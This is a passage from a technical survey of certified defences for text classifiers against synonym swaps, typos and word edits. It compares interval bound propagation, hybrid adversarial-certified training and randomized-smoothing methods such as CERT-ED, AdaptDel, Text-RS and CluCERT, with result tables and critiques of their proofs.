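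$$z_m=x+L\,(p_m-x).$$

The region with corners at *x* and all the $z_m$ contains every sentence within *L* swaps. Suppose a text has ten replaceable words and each swap can lower some hidden unit by 0.2. Word boxes allow a fall of 2.0, while the stretched region with *L* = 3 allows 0.6, which is the true maximum. The stretched region can also give a looser bound than word boxes. If one swap lowers the unit by 0.5 and the other nine by 0.1 each, the stretched region allows a fall of 1.5, compared with 1.4 from word boxes and a true maximum of 0.7. Taking the smaller of the two bounds would be safe.

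Their adversarial training used HotFlip, an attack that estimates from the gradient which swap raises the loss most. For sentences from film reviews (SST) and *L* = 3, the sets of variants were small enough to run the model on every one. The true robust accuracy is therefore known:

| Training | Synonyms: clean (%) | Synonyms: under HotFlip (%) | Synonyms: robust to all variants (%) | Typos: clean (%) | Typos: under HotFlip (%) | Typos: robust to all variants (%) |
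|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Random alterations | 85.4 | 72.7 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| IBP | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

Adversarial training was far less robust to typos than interval bound propagation (IBP), although the two looked equally robust under HotFlip attacks. A sentence had up to 1.4 million variants, and HotFlip missed many harmful ones. For synonym swaps, with at most 5,136 variants per sentence, adversarial training came within 1.9 points of IBP's robustness and had 3.3 points higher clean accuracy. A defender could certify the adversarially trained model in this setting by checking every variant of each sentence, but this works only for short sentences and few swaps.

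### A3T: searching some changes and bounding the others

A3T, from *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020), combines the two kinds of training in a single loss. It starts from a list of allowed transformations, each with a limit on how often the attacker may use it. For example, the attacker may delete up to two stop words (common words such as "the" and "is") and replace up to two words with synonyms.

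Intervals suit synonyms but not deletions, because a deletion shifts every later word by one position. A3T therefore splits the list. It searches for the most harmful deletions and then bounds the effect of all the synonym swaps around each result:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z\in A_k(x)}\bar\ell(\theta,z,y)\Big].$$

$A_k(x)$ contains the *k* worst texts that the search finds, and $\bar\ell(\theta,z,y)$ is IBP's upper bound on the loss over every text that the remaining transformations can produce from *z*. For "the plot is dull", the search might return "plot is dull", and IBP would then cover the synonyms of "plot" and "dull". During training, another weight balances this loss against the ordinary loss.

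Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni prove that the bounded region contains every text the bounded transformations can produce. They have no such guarantee for the searched part, since the search may miss the worst deletion. The combined loss can therefore be higher or lower than the true worst loss, so a low value does not certify the model. They measured robustness by running the finished model on every allowed variant of each test text, which is exact for those texts but practical only when the set of allowed changes is small. On AG News, the attacker could alter only the first 30 or 35 characters of a story.

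The next table gives three of their nine settings. The typos swap adjacent characters or replace a character with one from a neighbouring key. The word changes delete stop words, duplicate words or substitute synonyms, with up to two of each. "Robust" means correct on every variant.

| Training | AG News, typos: clean (%) | AG News, typos: robust (%) | SST-2, typos: clean (%) | SST-2, typos: robust (%) | SST-2, words: clean (%) | SST-2, words: robust (%) |
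|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.5 | 60.1 | 77.0 | 23.0 | 82.4 | 42.4 |
| Random alterations | 87.5 | 68.2 | 75.6 | 28.2 | 81.0 | 46.2 |
| HotFlip only | 86.6 | 84.9 | 71.4 | 34.8 | 81.2 | 51.0 |
| Intervals only | not given | 86.9 | 58.8 | 47.0 | not possible | not possible |
| A3T with HotFlip | 86.4 | 86.4 | 73.6 | 35.2 | 78.8 | 55.1 |
| A3T with full search | 86.9 | 86.8 | 70.2 | 48.7 | 77.7 | 59.8 |

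The SST-2 typos give the most direct evidence on text that adversarial search can recover clean accuracy lost to interval bounds. Intervals alone lowered clean accuracy by 18.2 points. Searching for the character swaps and bounding only the key replacements won back 11.4 of those points, and the model was slightly more robust as well. (The paper describes the intervals-only model as much less robust than both versions of A3T. By its own figures, that model was 1.7 points less robust than the version with full search and 11.8 points more robust than the version with HotFlip.)

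Compared with adversarial training alone, the effect on clean accuracy is usually the reverse for words. In the last setting, A3T with full search had 3.5 points less clean accuracy than HotFlip training and was 8.8 points more robust. Over all nine settings, its robust accuracy was higher by 7.8 points on average. (The paper gives 6.7, apparently because of a subtraction error in one table.)

A3T has not been tried on synonym swaps alone. In that case, it would handle every swap with interval bounds and reduce to IBP training. One could split the swaps, searching for the worst synonym for some words and bounding the rest, but Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni always bounded synonyms. They also chose each split by hand, and their bounds require a linear or convolutional first layer, which rules out recurrent networks.

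### Smaller boxes from better word vectors

Another way to reduce the damage from loose bounds is to start with smaller boxes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, train the word vectors themselves for this purpose. Their method, EIBC, minimises the following loss for each word *x*:

$$\sum_j\max_{s\in S_x}|v_j(x)-v_j(s)|\;+\;\alpha-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\min\big(d(x,n_i),\,\alpha\big).$$

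The first sum adds up the largest distance from the word to any of its synonyms in each coordinate *j*. The second part pushes the word away from *M* randomly chosen words $n_i$ until their distance *d* reaches α. For "good" in the earlier example, the largest distances are both 1, so the first sum is 2. If the one random word is "awful", at a distance of 6, and α = 10, the loss is 2 + 10 − 6 = 6. Halving the distances to the synonyms lowers the loss by 1. Moving "awful" to a distance of 10 lowers it by 4, and moving it further does not lower it more.

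Pushing words apart matters because chains of synonyms connect words as different as "good" and "terrible". Wang, Yang and colleagues found that all words drifted together and clean accuracy fell when α was small, while a large α made the boxes grow and certified accuracy fall.

These are the certified accuracies of their convolutional network under Jia and colleagues' synonym lists:

| Training | IMDB (%) | Yelp (%) | SST-2 (%) |
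|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 76.73 | 88.72 | 69.15 |
| EIBC, then one epoch of normal training | 72.37 | 89.51 | 66.86 |
| EIBC with IBP | 84.78 | 93.66 | 76.95 |

Part of the eight-point gain on IMDB comes from words outside the synonym vocabulary. Jia and colleagues deleted these words because a network could get certificates by relying on words the attacker cannot swap. Wang, Yang and colleagues kept many of them. With the smaller vocabulary, EIBC raised certified accuracy by 6.2 points, from 76.16% to 82.40%.

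Wang, Yang and colleagues plot clean accuracy only for EIBC with normal training, but their attack results give a lower limit for EIBC with IBP. Its accuracy under attack was 86.1% on 1,000 reviews, so its clean accuracy on those reviews was at least that high. Jia and colleagues' IBP network had a clean accuracy of 81%. Better word vectors therefore seem to recover several points of clean accuracy without adversarial training, although the larger network and vocabulary probably account for some of the difference.

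### Losses between the attack and the bound

Research on images has gone further in mixing adversarial and certified training. An attack gives a loss that is at most the true worst loss, and IBP gives one that is at least the true worst loss. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta,x_{\text{adv}},y)+\alpha\,\bar\ell(\theta,x,y).$$

If the attacked image has a loss of 0.4 and the bound is 3.0, giving the bound a weight of α = 0.01 makes the average loss 0.426. This average is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the model is robust. A separate verifier provides the guarantee after training. It splits each hard case into easier ones until its bounds give a definite answer or time runs out. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) calls a loss "expressive" if changing α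 can move it continuously from the pure attack loss to the pure bound.

COLT, an early method that combines attacks with bounds, encloses the possible values at a hidden layer and then runs the attack inside that region. SABR attacks the image first, draws a small box around the result and propagates only that box. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) attributes SABR's better accuracy to less error building up when the box is small. TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.

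The two newest methods, both from 2026, add a teacher network trained with ordinary adversarial training. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the certifiable network to match the teacher's internal features. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), trains the certifiable network so that its class scores on attacked images match the teacher's scores on clean ones. Melis and colleagues compiled these results, mostly from *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training. The fractions give the largest allowed change to each pixel value. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

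| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean (%) | CIFAR-10, 2/255: certified (%) | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean (%) | CIFAR-10, 8/255: certified (%) | TinyImageNet, 1/255: clean (%) | TinyImageNet, 1/255: certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 | 56.0 | 48.5 | 35.3 | 26.8 | 19.8 |
| SABR | 77.9 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 35.3 | 30.6 | 21.0 |
| TAPS | 77.1 | 64.2 | 50.0 | 35.3 | 30.6 | 22.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 35.4 | 36.0 | 27.7 |
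| CC-Dist | 81.6 | 64.6 | 55.1 | 35.5 | 43.8 | 27.9 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 35.8 | 40.1 | 28.2 |

COLT is missing from this comparison. De Palma writes that a later method, IBP-R, matched COLT for small input changes. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255, De Palma measured 79.6% clean accuracy and 60.8% certified accuracy for IBP-R.

At 2/255, MTL-IBP has 11.3 points more clean accuracy than IBP, and its certified accuracy is also higher. At 8/255, its clean accuracy is about six points higher than IBP's, and its certified accuracy is almost the same. Adversarial training still gives higher clean accuracy. De Palma's teacher for the 2/255 setting had 88.2% clean accuracy, nearly seven points more than its student, but the verifier could certify the teacher on only 1.2% of the first 500 test images.

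An experiment in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) separates the effect of the attack from that of the smaller weight on the bound. On CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP had 80.1% clean and 63.2% certified accuracy. Without the attack, clean accuracy rose to 81.2% and certified accuracy fell to 36.1%. The attack itself therefore lowers clean accuracy by about a point. It helps indirectly, by keeping the network certifiable when the weight on the bound is small, and this small weight preserves clean accuracy.

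Jia and colleagues' loss for text is MTL-IBP without the attack, since it mixes the bound with the loss on the clean review. Replacing the clean review with an attacked one might allow a much smaller κ than 0.8. SABR could also be adapted. Early in training, Jia and colleagues shrink each word's box towards the original word, and a SABR-style method would shrink it towards the synonym that an attack had chosen. No published experiment appears to have tried either idea, or the two teacher-based methods, on synonym swaps. One practical obstacle is the verifier's running time. De Palma allowed it up to 600 seconds per image, whereas IBP certified 1,000 film reviews in five seconds.

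### Recurrent networks and transformers

The best IBP results on text come from small convolutional networks and, on SNLI, from the simpler model that sums word vectors. Jia and colleagues' LSTM reached only 63.0% certified accuracy on IMDB, and they suspected that errors build up over its long chain of steps. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, demonstrate this buildup with a simple recurrent network whose two memory values rotate and shrink at every word. If each input can change by ε, the memory never moves by more than about 4.7ε, but IBP's box grows by roughly a fifth per word and has a half-width of about 22,700ε after 50 words.

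The growth occurs because interval bounds ignore cancellations, as in the two-unit example. Mamba and some other recent recurrent designs avoid it because they only multiply each memory value by a factor between 0 and 1 before adding new input. Xie and Alanwar prove that in such networks the recurrence adds no looseness beyond that of the individual steps. Clean accuracy can still suffer. They trained small networks to keep their certificates no matter how many times an altered passage is repeated before the text. On one task, a design based on minGRU kept more than 80% clean accuracy in every run, while Mamba fell below 78% in two of three.

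Transformers such as BERT are harder to bound because their attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. If *q* and *k* each lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most *q* and also at most *k*, and a fast verifier has to pick one of these limits. At *q* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.9, the product is 0.18, so the first limit is nearly exact and the second is five times too high. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) choose or blend the two limits for each product, which made the final bounds tighter in most of their tests. The tests covered small transformers and TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on sentiment data. The certificates covered small shifts of chosen word vectors, whereas a box of synonyms for every word is usually a much larger region.

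Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as still at a very early stage. Wang, Yang and colleagues say that EIBC with IBP does not carry over to BERT because the bounds on attention are too loose. CISS avoids this problem by applying IBP only to a small encoder. However, in Wang, Yang and colleagues' comparison, CISS with BERT has a certified accuracy of 75.25% on IMDB, about 9.5 points below EIBC's convolutional network under the same synonym lists.

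## Recovering clean accuracy by changing the noise or repairing the input

Unlike interval bounds, certificates based on sampling work for large transformers. With them, the defender can also change the random alterations or repair each altered text before passing it to the model. Either change can preserve clean accuracy without adversarial training.

### Masking or deleting words

SAFER and WordDP replace words with listed synonyms, so their certificates cover only swaps from a list. RanMASK hides random words behind a mask symbol, and its certificate covers any replacement word at all. Suppose a text has *n* words, each masked copy keeps *s* of them, and the attacker changes *d*. If a copy hides all the changed words, it is the same copy with or without the attack. The share of copies that the attack can affect is therefore

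$$\Delta=1-\binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

With two classes, the top label keeps its lead if its share of the votes exceeds 0.5 + Δ. If each copy keeps ten words of a 100-word text, Δ is 0.10 for one changed word, 0.48 for six and 0.53 for seven, so even a unanimous vote certifies at most six changes. If each copy kept half the words, a single change could affect half of the votes, and no text could be certified.

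CERT-ED deletes words instead of masking them. A shortened copy does not show how many words the original had, so the certificate also covers insertions and deletions. For example, "the plot is dull" and "the plot is really dull" can both shrink to "plot dull". If CERT-ED deletes each word with probability *p*, and the top two labels have vote shares $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the certificate covers

$$r=\left\lfloor\log_p\left(1-\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2}\right)\right\rfloor$$

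edits of any kind. At *p* = 0.9, shares of 0.95 and 0.05 give 5.67, which rounds down to five edits.

Huang and colleagues varied the deletion rate for RoBERTa. SatNews is a set of reliable and unreliable news articles that average 385 words.

| Words deleted | IMDB: clean (%) | IMDB: median edits certified | SatNews: clean (%) | SatNews: median edits certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 93.47 | none | 94.22 | none |
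| 50% | 94.34 | 0 | 94.97 | 0 |
| 60% | 93.16 | 1 | 96.53 | 1 |
| 70% | 93.00 | 1 | 95.03 | 1 |
| 80% | 89.60 | 1 | 95.60 | 2 |
| 90% | 88.26 | 2 | 93.18 | 5 |
| 95% | 85.58 | 3 | 92.07 | 8 |
| 99% | 68.02 | 6 | 85.81 | 16 |

With 60% of the words deleted, the median text is certified against one arbitrary edit, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. Compared with an undefended model, accuracy is 0.3 points lower on IMDB and 2.3 points higher on SatNews. Random deletion probably acts as a regulariser, as adversarial training can, and averaging 1,000 copies may also correct some mistakes.

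Larger guarantees reduce clean accuracy more, especially on IMDB. Huang and colleagues suggest that a film review's label can depend on a single word such as "not", which will be missing from most copies.

Clean accuracy also depends on whether words are masked or deleted. With 90% of the words removed, RanMASK's clean accuracy on IMDB was 86.87%, 1.4 points below CERT-ED's. At 95%, RanMASK scored exactly 50%, the same as a classifier that always gives the same answer, while CERT-ED still scored 85.58%. The model may handle long runs of mask symbols poorly. On the short news stories of AG News, RanMASK did slightly better than CERT-ED, with 93.91% against 93.33% when 80% of the words were removed.

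### Fitting the deletion rate to the length of the text

A single deletion rate suits some texts badly. At 90%, a 50-word review shrinks to about five words, while a 1,000-word review keeps about 100, which may be more than the classifier needs. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate rise with the length |*x*|:

$$\psi(x)=\max\left(p_{\min},\;1-\frac{k}{|x|}\right).$$

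For IMDB, $p_{\min}$ is 0.9 and *k* is 23. The deletion rate is then 95% for a review of 462 words and 97.7% for one of 1,000 words, so both keep about 23 words. Reviews shorter than average still lose 90% of their words, because a lower rate could leave them without a certificate.

This creates a problem for the proof, because an attacker who inserts or deletes a word changes the text's length and therefore its deletion rate. WordDP's proof overlooks a similar dependence on the input. The AdaptDel proof accounts for it. Let $\bar{x}$ be the attacked text, and consider a shortened copy that keeps *i* words which both texts share. The attack multiplies the probability of drawing that copy by

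$$\frac{\psi(\bar{x})^{|\bar{x}|-i}\,(1-\psi(\bar{x}))^{i}}{\psi(x)^{|x|-i}\,(1-\psi(x))^{i}}.$$

If the attacker adds one word to the 462-word review, a copy with 23 words becomes about 5% less likely and one with 46 words about 10% less likely. At a fixed rate of 95%, every copy would become 5% less likely. The proof assumes the worst case by assigning the top label's votes to the copies that lose the most probability, starting with the largest loss. The bound depends only on the vote shares, the lengths of the original and edited texts, and the number of words they share, so checking every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements doesn't require running the model again.

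A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into groups by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. On IMDB, the best number is the one that certifies the most edits while keeping certified accuracy at 75% or more on 200 training reviews per group. The base model trains on deletion rates drawn at random between 70% and 99%, because the final rates are not yet known.

The next table gives clean accuracy and the mean number of certified edits, counting misclassified texts as zero. Here Yelp has five labels, one for each star rating, and SpamAssassin is a set of emails.

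| Defence | Yelp: clean (%) | Yelp: edits | IMDB: clean (%) | IMDB: edits | SpamAssassin: clean (%) | SpamAssassin: edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.25 | none | 93.48 | none | 98.02 | none |
| RanMASK | 57.15 | 0.61 | 86.87 | 2.33 | 97.65 | 5.09 |
| CERT-ED | 58.57 | 0.75 | 88.26 | 2.35 | 97.81 | 5.03 |
| AdaptDel | 56.98 | 0.99 | 87.99 | 2.86 | 97.73 | 6.25 |
| AdaptDel+ | 56.22 | 0.77 | 88.06 | 2.77 | 96.93 | 12.35 |

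AdaptDel extends the guarantee at nearly the same clean accuracy, but it does not recover the five points lost on IMDB or the 12 lost on Yelp. A defender could try to trade the longer guarantee for a lower deletion rate. At a minimum rate of 80%, AdaptDel's clean accuracy on IMDB was 90.59%, one point above CERT-ED's. At 70%, it was 91.29%, 1.7 points below CERT-ED's. These differences are too large to be sampling error on 25,000 test reviews and probably reflect variation between training runs, so AdaptDel shows no clear gain in clean accuracy.

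The AdaptDel paper's main result is a certified region up to 30 orders of magnitude larger, measured by the number of texts inside it, which corresponds to only four or five more edits. The vocabulary has about 50,000 words and an edit can go almost anywhere in the text, so each extra edit multiplies the count by about ten million. The gain came only on the spam and unreliable-news datasets. On LUN, another set of news articles, AdaptDel+ more than doubled the mean number of certified edits but lowered clean accuracy from CERT-ED's 98.20% to 95.09%.

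A defender can also guarantee a label against larger changes to the input without adding noise, by protecting only one of the labels. Delattre and colleagues do this for their text-and-image filters, certifying only the "unsafe" label and requiring its average score to stay above a threshold far below one half. The same idea would work for a spam filter with random deletion. If 95% of the copies of an email look like spam at a deletion rate of 90%, the usual threshold of one half certifies the label against five replaced words, and a threshold of 0.2 would certify it against 13. The filter would flag more legitimate email, however, because it would have to flag every message for which more than a fifth of the copies look like spam.

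### Noise on the word vectors

UniT adds the same amount of Gaussian noise to every word's vector. *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced Text-RS, which learns a separate amount for each word. The amount starts at the largest distance between the word and its nearest synonyms, and training can then reduce it. The loss has two further terms. One penalises differences between the scores with and without noise, and the other pulls synonyms' vectors together while pushing other words' vectors away.

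The paper compares Text-RS with two forms of adversarial training, ATFL and ASCL, and with two certified defences. All figures are for IMDB. GA is a genetic algorithm attack.

| Training or defence | BERT: clean (%) | BERT: under BERT-Attack (%) | CNN: clean (%) | CNN: under GA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.4 | 10.5 | 88.8 | 7.3 |
| ATFL | 88.2 | 32.6 | 86.5 | 70.7 |
| ASCL | 89.5 | 37.1 | 87.1 | 79.7 |
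| IBP | not tested | not tested | 83.2 | 77.5 |
| RanMASK | 90.4 | 35.2 | 85.6 | 75.0 |
| Text-RS | 91.2 | 38.3 | 86.7 | 82.3 |

Text-RS has higher clean accuracy than some adversarial training methods in some settings. With BERT, Text-RS lost 0.2 points of clean accuracy, while ATFL lost 3.2. With a convolutional network (CNN), ASCL had slightly higher clean accuracy than Text-RS. On AG News, also with a CNN, ATFL scored 92.7% on clean text and Text-RS scored 90.4%. The comparison leaves out FreeLB++, which raised BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB in other tests.

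In another experiment with the convolutional network on IMDB, adding noise only at prediction time lowered clean accuracy from 88.8% to 78.4%. Training on the noise, with the penalty on changed scores, raised it to 85.1%. Learning the amount of noise added 0.5 points, and pulling the synonyms together added another 1.1. So most of the recovery came from training on random noise, without a search for the worst case.

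The robustness figures in the table are accuracies under attack. Zhang, Yao and colleagues report no certified accuracy, although they do give a theorem. If an attacker replaces *d* words and can move the *i*-th word's vector by at most $\delta_i$, the prediction is safe when

$$\sigma_i\ge\frac{2\sqrt{d}\,\delta_i}{\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)}$$

for every replaced word, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its noise and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the top two vote shares. With shares of 0.95 and 0.05 and $\delta_i=0.3$, one swap needs a standard deviation of at least 0.18 and 100 swaps need 1.8.

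The theorem assumes that the noise stays the same when the attacker changes the text. In Text-RS, the amount of noise depends on the word, so replacing the word also changes the noise. An invented example with one-dimensional word vectors shows how this can break the guarantee. Suppose the base model predicts "negative" when the noisy value is between −2 and 2, and "positive" otherwise. The original word is at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so "negative" gets 95.4% of the votes and the formula certifies any shift below 1.69. A synonym is at 0.5, well within that limit, but its standard deviation is 4, so "negative" gets only 38% of the votes and the label changes.

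The theorem therefore does not cover Text-RS as Zhang, Yao and colleagues built it. According to Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, a sound certificate exists for Gaussian noise that depends on the input, but it allows the amount of noise to vary only slightly in high dimensions.

Text-CRS matches the kind of noise to the kind of edit. For synonyms, Zhang and colleagues replace SAFER's uniform sampling with a staircase-shaped distribution, which makes close synonyms more likely than distant ones. They shuffle words to certify against reordering, add Gaussian noise to the word vectors to handle insertion, and blank out random vectors to handle deletion. They report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% across AG News, Amazon reviews and IMDB.

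The certificates for insertion and deletion cover only some insertions and deletions. Text-CRS treats a deletion as blanking a word and moving it to the end, and limits the total distance that words move. Deleting the first word of a 100-word text that fills the model's input moves that word 99 places and the other 99 words one place each, a total of 198. Huang and colleagues show that the limit cannot exceed the input length, here 100, even with a unanimous vote, so this deletion can't be certified. The certificate can still cover deletions near the end of a text, or in texts much shorter than the input length, because words move less.

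### Repairing the altered text

A general-purpose large language model is rarely trained on text with most of the words masked. Retraining it is expensive, and impossible for someone who can only send it queries. In self-denoised smoothing, which Ji and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model fills in the masked words and then classifies the completed text. This text looks more like ordinary writing, but each masked copy needs an extra run of the model, and the method does not check that the inserted words keep the meaning.

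*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix both problems. It first uses a language model to rank the words of the text by importance and keeps a fixed number of them. It then makes 1,000 copies of this shorter text, keeping a random part of each and replacing the other words with synonyms from WordNet and similar sources. A small BERT model turns each copy into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups copies with similar vectors. Only copies in the largest group count towards the vote, on the assumption that copies whose meaning has changed are scattered among the smaller groups.

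The next table gives results for Vicuna, an open language model. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that change a correct label.

| Defence | AG News: clean (%) | AG News: TextBugger success (%) | SST-2: clean (%) | SST-2: TextBugger success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 82.3 | 47.1 | 84.2 | 52.3 |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 84.1 | 34.4 | 90.4 | 44.6 |
| CluCERT | 84.3 | 29.8 | 91.0 | 41.3 |

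Compared with masking alone, repairing the text raised clean accuracy by about two points on AG News and six or seven on SST-2. Self-denoised smoothing had already achieved almost all of this gain. CluCERT mainly adds speed, since looking up synonyms made it about 6.8 times faster. The paper gives no clean accuracy for Vicuna without a defence, so the remaining loss of accuracy is unknown. A fine-tuned BERT scores about 94.5% on AG News, ten points more than any of these three methods.

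Wang, Jin and colleagues also report certificates for ChatGPT-3.5, but these are not guarantees. On AG News, CluCERT certified an average of 3.51 changed words, compared with 3.08 for self-denoised smoothing and 2.78 for RanMASK.

CluCERT's proof uses the same Δ as masking and assumes that a copy stays the same if all the changed words in it are hidden. This is true when a mask symbol hides them, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces. If an attacker changes "dull" to "quiet", copies that replace this word will contain synonyms of "quiet" instead of synonyms of "dull". The proof also doesn't account for the fact that the attack can change which words the language model ranks as important and which copies form the largest group.

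The certificate also reduces Δ by multiplying it by γ, which represents how often a changed word alters the prediction. Wang, Jin and colleagues do not bound γ but set it to the top label's vote share, assuming that whether a copy keeps a changed word is independent of the model's vote. Attackers choose words for which this is false. Suppose each copy keeps 30% of the words and the correct label gets 75% of the votes. The rule certifies one change because 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.525, which is above one half. But if the model classifies every copy that keeps "dull" correctly because of that word, replacing it can flip all of those votes and reduce the share to 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45.

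### Why the certificates cannot be ranked on one scale

SAFER's certificate allows the attacker to change every word, but only to listed synonyms, while RanMASK's allows only a few words to be changed, but to any other word. A review's predicted label can be safe against 50 synonym swaps and still change when "good" becomes "bad". Another review's label can be safe against any two replacements and still change after ten synonym swaps.

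A replacement is one kind of edit, so a CERT-ED certificate for two edits includes everything in a RanMASK certificate for two replacements. Either certificate would also cover WordDP's attacker if its certified number is at least *L*. WordDP's tests start at *L* = 5. RanMASK and CERT-ED both certify six changes for the median SpamAssassin email, which is enough to cover *L* = 5, but only two for the median IMDB review.

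Huang and colleagues compare RanMASK with CERT-ED by counting the texts inside each certified region, but such counts do not help with synonyms. Two arbitrary word replacements in an average IMDB review give about $10^{14}$ texts, while Jia and colleagues' synonym lists give $10^{31}$ variants of the median review. The second set is far larger, but it excludes nearly all of the texts in the first, most of which are nonsense.

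Certificates against arbitrary word changes also cover changes that ought to alter the label. CluCERT's tests include GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. A valid certificate for one arbitrary change would require the model to give the same answer after "3 apples" becomes "5 apples". On a short film review, the model would have to ignore an inserted "not". Random deletion therefore loses some of its clean accuracy on IMDB because it must guarantee much more than resistance to synonyms, and a defender concerned only with synonym swaps does not need to accept that loss.

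### Adding adversarial training to these defences

The AdaptDel and Text-RS papers also use adversarial training as a baseline. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues attacked 200 IMDB reviews to compare AdaptDel with FreeLB. FreeLB had 94.0% clean accuracy, at least five points more than AdaptDel. Under the TextFooler attack, FreeLB's accuracy fell to 10.0%, while AdaptDel's was 48.5%. Under Clare, an attack that can also insert words, FreeLB was more accurate, at 73.5% against AdaptDel's 66.5%.

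To combine adversarial training with masking or deletion, a defender could shift the vectors of the words that remain in each copy and train on the worst shift. This would add little computation because the copies are so short. One epoch of AdaptDel training on IMDB took 50 seconds, compared with 258 for ordinary training on full reviews. A ten-step attack needs about 11 times as many runs of the model, so an epoch would take roughly 550 seconds, about twice as long as ordinary training. The defender might then be able to delete fewer words for the same guarantee, as with SmoothAdv's noise. Training cannot recover a reviewer's verdict when the words that express it have been deleted, so CAT-RS's selective attacks would probably be useful here too.

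Text-RS would need the smallest change. It already penalises the difference between scores with and without random noise. Replacing that noise with the worst shift an attack can find would give a loss much like TRADES. SmoothAdv's attack on the model's average output under noise also applies directly, because the noise is Gaussian and the inputs are vectors.

CluCERT can access ChatGPT-3.5 only through queries, so the classifier cannot be trained. The remaining option is to train the component that repairs the text. Hedayatnia and colleagues did this for images, with mixed effects on clean accuracy.
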